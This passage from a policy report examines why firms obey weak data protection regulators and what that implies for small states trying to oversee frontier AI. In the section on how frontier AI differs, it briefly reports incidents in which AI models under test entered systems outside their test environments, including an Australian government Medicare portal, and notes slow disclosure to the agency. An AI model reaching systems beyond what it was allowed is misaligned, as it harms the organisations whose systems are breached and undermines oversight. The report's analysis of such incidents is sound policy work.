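Authorities announced most of the successes in the table themselves. A letter that a company ignores usually goes unreported unless someone sues, as someone did over Kenya's letters to Worldcoin. Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, recalled in November 2026 that some institutions replied "Who are you?" when her office began writing to them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), and none of those institutions appears in any list of cases.

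Publicised cases can greatly overstate how often firms comply. Suppose an authority writes 100 letters and firms obey 20. The authority announces all 20, while journalists and courts reveal five of the 80 refusals. An observer sees 25 cases and a success rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson note that many African authorities do not publish their enforcement actions, and the campaign group Paradigm Initiative called their activities "shrouded in secrecy" (Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*). The fullest international survey is the Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024), which asked members about 2022. Of the 78 authorities that replied, 59 publish decisions and 61 name offenders. Those 61 had named 615 organisations, or about ten each. But 59 members did not reply, and 42 of the 78 that did were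 European, so the census probably misses the most secretive and the poorest authorities. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), which tracks misinformation laws, has a similar limitation and warns that the enforcement it can observe may cluster where governments are better at reporting it.

Some successes are hidden as well, especially the early, quiet settlements that would best fit the precedent explanation, while blocks always make the news. The table may therefore overstate the role of blocking relative to precedent, and it probably still overstates how often firms obey.

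The comparison may mislead most about demands that cost little to meet. Nigeria's data protection chief said in October 2026 that registrations and audit filings that year were below 5 per cent of the expected level (EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*). Most of the organisations that failed to file are presumably local and had received no individual order. Registering would have cost them little, so a low cost is not enough to secure compliance unless the authority singles the firm out.

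### Budgets and staff

An authority needs staff to send letters and check the replies. By April 2026, 44 of the African Union's member states had a data protection law and 37 had a working authority, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson cite median figures for 2018 from an IAPP analysis of an earlier census.

| Region | Median budget | Median staff |
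|---|---|---|
| Africa | $500,000 | 14 |
| Latin America | $400,000 | 13 |
| North America | $58 million | 647 |

The African median works out at about $36,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, rent, computers and lawyers. Asian authorities are less uniformly poor. According to IAPP's *How DPA budget and staffing levels mirror national differences*, authorities in Asia and Oceania together had larger budgets and staffs than Europe's, but the combined region includes Australia and Japan as well as much poorer countries.

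Newer figures are less complete. Kenya's authority projected in 2022 that it would be 76 per cent short of the resources it needed (Future of Privacy Forum's *African DPAs Strategies Report* (2022)). Nigeria's government has been sued for failing to fund its authority, and Mauritius's authority has complained of cuts (IAPP's *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*). One African regulator told Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson that the office had a planned staff of about 35 but only about three people on longer contracts. A former regulator in Latin America said that investigating a data breach takes computer scientists, who don't join because they can earn much more elsewhere.

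This helps explain why regulators in Uganda and the Philippines relied on what companies told them. It also limits what more legal power would achieve. In the census, 92 per cent of authorities could order a company to comply, 87 per cent could ban it from processing data and 76 per cent could fine it. A minority of authorities therefore cannot fine, and most of those can still give orders. The census does not record how many orders companies obeyed. The only such rate in these cases is Hong Kong's 96 per cent for doxxing posts, which concerns the demand that is easiest for companies to meet.

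South Africa's regulator can impose fines but has had trouble collecting them. It has issued several seven-figure fines since 2021, but they have not been paid because the public bodies it fined challenged them in court, as Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines*.

### Large fines and the law in practice

European regulators can impose large fines, yet companies there often break data protection law, which suggests that the size of fines is not weak regulators' main problem. *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reviews 22 independent studies of what happened after the EU's and California's data protection laws took effect, and none found meaningful compliance. One found that, of 2,000 prominent websites in 2019, 92 per cent tracked visitors before giving any notice and 85 per cent tracked them as much or more after they opted out.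 More than 18 months after the EU law began to apply, the Irish regulator checked the cookies of 38 large organisations and found 92 per cent breaking the rules.

European data protection authorities can fine companies, but on average they do so in only 1.3 per cent of cases (noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*). The share ranges from 6.84 per cent in Slovakia to 0.03 per cent in the Netherlands, whose authority had a budget of €37 million in 2023 and imposed €1.98 million in fines (PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*). Many complaints are minor or end once the company corrects its mistake, so a low rate of fines does not prove that companies escape enforcement. It does mean that p, the probability of a fine in the deterrence model, is small.

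Fines have still had some effect. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) argues that before 2018, when penalties were low, some advertising companies may have found it rational to break the law, and that compliance then improved dramatically in many sectors. It does not measure that improvement, and it attributes the continuing breaches in online advertising to weak enforcement.

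*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) offers a better test, using visits to the same popular websites from servers in ten countries. A program opened each site for 60 seconds without touching the cookie banner and counted the connections to advertising, analytics and social media trackers. On the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, visits from Germany and Spain recorded an average of 4.8 trackers, compared with 9.7 for visits from the other eight countries. Because the sites are the same, their operators must be adjusting the tracking to the visitor's location.

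Yu and colleagues rate enforcement as low in Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa and as medium in South Korea and Canada, yet global sites treated all six much alike. California and Australia, also rated medium, had the most trackers, probably because their laws let sites track people who have not objected. Somewhat stronger enforcement outside Europe seems to have made little difference. Europe differs from these places in several ways, including its fines, the size of its market and a separate law on cookies, so the study cannot show which of these differences leads sites to track less there.

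Firms also openly refuse to pay very large fines. *Why fines alone cannot stop big tech from behaving badly* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that the message board 4chan would not pay fines under Britain's Online Safety Act, and argues that inspections and better-resourced regulators work better than fines alone. It also describes a study of Israeli childcare centres that began charging parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for rather than as breaking a rule. A fine of $16 a day might lead a firm to treat a regulator's order the same way, although no case in the table shows this.

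### How to tell the explanations apart

The ideal evidence would be one firm facing the same demand in two countries that differ in a single respect, but such cases are hard to find. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) compared websites whose main European audience was in a country that began enforcing by the end of 2018 with websites whose audience was in a country that began later or not at all. Visits fell in both groups, even before the later countries began enforcing, and the two groups had converged by 18 months. Countries may have started early because they had more staff or more complaints, so the researchers did not try to estimate the effect of enforcement.

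Ghana could provide a test of whether firms comply because they fear losing market access. Its largest data protection fine is about $10,500, which is trivial for Meta, and its government has no record of election shutdowns like Uganda's. If Ghana's authority sent WhatsApp the same orders as Uganda's and the company obeyed, fear of being blocked would seem unnecessary to explain compliance. The test would be imperfect because WhatsApp could reuse the documents it has already written for Uganda.

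If Hong Kong's government carries out its November 2026 plan to let the privacy commissioner impose fines, researchers could test the effect of fines by comparing how quickly companies answer the same kind of letter before and after the change. They would have to start measuring response times early, because companies may anticipate the change, as WhatsApp seems to have done in Brazil in 2021.

To test whether concern for reputation makes firms comply, an authority could choose at random which of its letters to publicise. If firms obeyed 12 of 20 publicised letters and 6 of 20 private ones, the difference could still be due to chance, so several authorities would need to pool their results.

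An authority could also test whether a company cares more about reputation or precedent by offering it the same terms with and without publication. A company mainly worried about others demanding the same terms should choose the private version. Nigeria's data commission and Meta kept their settlement private, but nobody outside knows which side asked for that.

The simplest improvement would be a public log of every letter an authority sends, with the date of the reply, left blank if none came. Kassait's office could have kept one from its first letters, and it would have included every reply that asked "Who are you?"

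## What the cases predict for states that want to oversee frontier AI

Nearly all of the 24 demands concerned a service that people in the country were already using. A government worried about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them) may want similar product safeguards, such as a chatbot that refuses to make sexual images of real people. It may also want a say over how a company builds, tests and uses a model before anyone in the country can buy it. The cases are good evidence of how firms respond to demands for product safeguards, but weak evidence of how they would respond to demands about what they do before release.

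Privacy regulators came closest to influencing how companies develop AI when they objected to training on users' data. LinkedIn stopped training on Hong Kong users' data, and Meta stopped training on Brazilians'. But both companies kept building models with other people's data, and neither regulator affected how powerful those models became or how the companies tested them.

### How frontier AI differs

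A frontier model can do harm before its release, in a country where nobody has used it. Regulators there can't wait for it to arrive, as they can with an app, which generally does harm where people use it. On 18 June 2026 a research model OpenAI was testing got into a restricted Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI told the agency 84 days later, on 10 September, and said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the warning went to a public inbox. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not have prevented the breach, because the model was running in OpenAI's own tests.

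Other companies have had similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident.

A company can also withhold a new model instead of adapting it. Companies that threaten to leave a country, as Meta did in Nigeria, seldom go, because they would lose users and revenue they already have, but a company that withholds an unreleased model loses no existing users of that model. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images from the European Union, a market of about 450 million people, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It would presumably be more willing to withhold a model from a smaller market such as Uganda.

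Suppose a company earns 50 billion dollars a year and expects a new model to add 10 per cent to that. A small country demands four weeks to test the model before launch. Delaying the launch worldwide would cost the company about 385 million dollars (50 billion × 0.1 × 4 ÷ 52). If the company earns 20 million dollars a year in that country, delaying only that country's launch would cost about 154,000 dollars. The company would launch everywhere else first, and the test would come too late to prevent harm that starts abroad.

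Safety claims are also harder to check than privacy notices. Nine reporters with ordinary accounts could show that Grok still made sexualised images. Finding out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists, and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body and one of the best-funded testers, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The small authorities in the earlier cases are unlikely to do better.

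Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies, so a regulator has nobody it can order to withdraw them. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot app, which returned in April. During the suspension, anyone in Seoul could still download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

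Finally, a government may have little power to threaten a ban if it wants the model more than the company wants customers in that country. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They asked for mandatory testing before release, but didn't want it to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Rwanda agreed in February 2026 to use Anthropic's models in health and education, and a government would find it hard to threaten to block a model that its health ministry had come to depend on.

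Frontier companies need land and electricity for data centres, which gives some smaller states leverage. Worldcoin was easiest to stop where it needed premises, and a government that hosts the computers a company trains on has a similar hold over it. The most likely example is the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre, but the American government has the stronger hold because it controls exports of the chips inside.

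### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Researchers have checked whether frontier companies kept two sets of promises to governments that had no power to punish a breach. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, which 15 of them made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company invites outsiders to attack its models in search of flaws. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

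The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft, and the average for that commitment was 17 per cent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but it cannot exceed 20.8 (5 × 66.7 ÷ 16), because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7.

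These scores may be too low for companies that guard their weights well but don't disclose it. Nobody scored the companies before they made the commitments, so we can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. Many of the points may be for things a company would have done anyway. For future commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report after about six months on what they did for each one.

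At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below an intolerable level. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

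Only 60 per cent of the companies published a framework, even though doing so is just paper compliance. Firms complied more often with easy demands in the data protection and platform cases. A likely reason for the difference is that no regulator wrote by name to the eight companies that published nothing, as with Nigeria's general filing duties.

### Testing access in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has persuaded companies to let it test their models, although no law obliges them to. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Progress was slow at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had allowed any testing before release. The institute and its American counterpart published test results for a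 new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some only after release.

None of the three explanations for compliance with weak regulators fits this case very well. Nobody threatened to block ChatGPT in Britain, and a company that feared precedent would have refused, since other governments could ask for the same. Reputation may have mattered, because Sunak announced the companies' promise before they had kept it. But the institute could also help the companies find dangerous flaws before release, when they could repair them quietly. Its staff included specialists in hacking and biological weapons, and the government could draw on secret knowledge that companies lack.

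Companies may also have hoped to prevent a law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. It has yet to pass any, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now prioritises an international agreement. The companies seem to have kept giving access after the immediate threat of a law faded, which suggests that they value the testing itself. They still decide which version the institute sees and for how long, and the institute has no power to delay a release.

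Few other governments have anything similar. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. Kenya belongs to an international network of testing bodies, and in 2025 it joined other members in testing two models in ten languages, including Swahili. Both models had downloadable weights, so the testers did not need a company's permission. No published account shows an African or Latin American government testing a leading company's closed model before release.

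### Three accords in late 2026

Governments sought new promises from frontier companies in the autumn of 2026.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Proposed on 30 November 2026, for 2027 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and several smaller firms | None yet |
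| Governments | United States | Nine, including Japan and Sierra Leone | Britain hopes for the G20 |
| Outside checks | Each company hires its own auditor | Independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Penalty | None | None | None announced |

The White House accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. President Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino, and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies must form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have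 minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The cases suggest that most of the companies will meet the December deadline, because hiring an auditor is cheap for firms of their size. Missing it would also embarrass them in front of a president who can hurt them in many other ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Foreign governments gain little from them, because the auditor reports to the company's own board.

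The Paris Call offers other states more on paper. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which a regulator in Freetown could use free of charge. The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut a model down even during training. But they qualified their promise of outside evaluation with the words in the table and by requiring that it fit existing practices and arrangements, so a company that has never allowed outside evaluation could say it is following its existing practice.

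The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The later text also lists verification among the urgent priorities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks teeth.

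Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, wants the group to agree a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and confidence that AI serves the public. Britain also offers other countries the expertise of its institute, which could matter more to a small state than the compact's wording. The latest Budget gave another 500 million pounds to testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If only a tenth of that went to testing, it would still be more than a hundred times the median annual budget of an African data protection authority.

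### AI laws with small fines

Several countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have passed or proposed AI laws, and most of the penalties would be trivial for a frontier company.

| Country | Law or bill | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Left to the government to set |
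| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force since January 2026 | Small administrative fines |
| Peru | AI law of 2023, with detailed rules from 2025 | None of its own |
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 | 50 million reais (about $9 million) per breach |
| Chile | Bill that the government introduced in May 2024 | About $1.5 million |
| Nigeria | Digital economy bill | 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of revenue |

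These laws mostly regulate products by banning certain uses, requiring companies to label AI-generated content, or setting rules for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. South Korea's law also regulates the developers of the largest models. A developer that trains a model with at least 10^26 calculations must assess and reduce the model's risks and report the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must name a local representative.

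The Korean fine equals about two seconds of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, so the law will test how far companies obey an AI regulator that can barely punish them. The requirement to appoint a local representative will be a better test than the safety duties, because the European Union already requires similar safety work for the largest models. The European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover since August 2026, so a company that sends the Korean regulator a good risk report may just have translated the one it wrote for the Commission.

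### Six predictions

The confidence levels below are judgements that start from how often firms met the 24 demands. They are lower where the record probably overstates compliance because it leaves out ignored letters. Each prediction runs to the end of 2028. "Small state" means one outside the United States, China and the European Union that cannot impose a fine large enough to matter.

| Subject | Prediction | Condition | Confidence | What would refute it |
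|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | A frontier company registers, names a contact or publishes a local notice within a year | The regulator writes to it by name | 80% in each case | Companies meet fewer than six of the first ten such requests |
| Local safeguards | The company changes its product in that country within three months | The state has blocked a service before, and the company can make the change locally | 65% in each case | Companies change the product in fewer than four of the first ten disputes |
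| Test access | No African or Latin American government tests a leading closed model before release | It relies on its own law, without a larger state's institute | 90% | One published test |
| Incident reports | A company takes more than 30 days to warn a small state that its model has breached a system there | No larger state has set a shorter binding deadline that covers the incident | 65% in each case | Three such warnings in a row within 30 days |
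| Limits on training | No company caps or postpones a training run because a small state asks | The state does not host the computers | 97% | One documented case |
| Joint action | A joint statement wins no safeguard that a larger market has not already won | The signatories threaten no sanction | 85% | One such safeguard, with evidence that the statement caused it |

The thresholds for refuting the predictions in the "each case" rows allow for chance. If the true success rate for notices is 80 per cent, a set of ten would have fewer than six successes only about 3 per cent of the time. A fair test of that prediction would need a public log of requests.

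Local safeguards depend on what a company can change for one country. It can easily confine an image filter or a warning in the local language to Malaysia, but not the removal of something a model learned in training. The 65 per cent estimate therefore covers filters, age checks and settings. It assumes the state blocks one service that people can do without, as Indonesia did with Grok. For a state that has never blocked anything, 30 per cent would be closer. Companies met two in ten of the costlier demands when there was no credible threat of a block, and the 30 per cent is slightly higher because more of these changes will already exist in Europe.

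The prediction about test access applies to governments that try to order companies to grant it. Companies could still invite several Asian governments to test their models. Japan already has an agreement, Singapore and South Korea have testing institutes, and frontier companies want business in all three countries. An African government might also send staff to work alongside Britain's institute, which would not refute the prediction but might be nearly as useful to that government as direct access.

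The prediction about incident reporting has the thinnest evidence, since it relies mostly on the Australian case. OpenAI apologised for the breach and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI. Public embarrassment made OpenAI answer questions, but only after the breach had become known. A small state could improve its chances of a prompt warning with little effort by giving every frontier company the address of someone who will read it, because a company can more easily excuse a long silence if it cannot find the right official.

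The prediction about training is nearly certain mainly because delaying a training run affects a company's sales everywhere and its position against every rival, while a small state's market adds almost nothing to what the company would lose by refusing. The prediction doesn't cover requests to exclude local people's data, which companies have already granted in Hong Kong and Brazil.

States could achieve much more if they were prepared to block a company together. Suppose a safeguard costs 15 million dollars to build and run, however many countries receive it. Ten countries are each worth 20 million dollars a year to the company, and refusing adds a 30 per cent chance of a year-long block in each. The expected loss from refusing is 6 million dollars if one country acts alone and 60 million if all ten act together, so the company complies only with the joint demand. Such a threat would succeed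 only perhaps 55 per cent of the time, because companies would expect some governments to drop out when their voters complained.

Southeast Asia is the most likely place for such a threat. The Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* suggests that the region's governments agree on what they expect of AI companies, including risk assessments and talks with regulators before a product launches. It warns that separate bans would leave people in the weakest countries exposed. In the Grok case, though, each of the three governments settled for assurances made to it alone.

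### Backing a treaty or a larger state's rules

The opposing view is that small states should spend little effort on their own orders and instead support a treaty or a larger state's rules. They have few qualified staff, and a dispute over a chatbot in one country could occupy all of them. They also risk losing access to a technology they badly want. They get many of the benefits anyway, as Hong Kong's teenagers did when LinkedIn excluded under-18s from AI training.

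This argument is strongest for what happens inside the company. Bradford's account of how European rules spread applies well here, because a company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If the European Commission makes a developer fix a dangerous flaw before release, people in Nairobi also get the safer model, at no expense to Kenya's government. A small state that demanded its own test would probably only delay the launch.

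It is much weaker for product safeguards, because companies make separate versions of those for different jurisdictions, as WhatsApp did with its European privacy policy and X did with its limits on Grok's images.

Relying on larger states also assumes that they will act. The White House prefers voluntary promises, and Britain is waiting for an international agreement before it legislates. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. A treaty without those two would leave out most of the companies it was meant to bind, and one with them will probably take years and contain only what both can accept. Even in Europe, companies choose which voluntary commitments to accept. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, although it still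 has to obey the law behind it.

A treaty could still give small states access to test results that no company would send them individually. The leaders who signed the September call want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify claims and convene governments when models become dangerously capable. Kenya or Kazakhstan would have a seat there. Sierra Leone only had to sign the Paris Call to be listed as a supporter.

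A government can send notices to AI companies and support a treaty at the same time. An official can draft a notice to a chatbot company in a few weeks, and diplomats do most of the work of supporting a treaty. Kenya's president, for example, signed the September call eight months after the country's data commissioner confirmed that Worldcoin had deleted Kenyans' iris scans.
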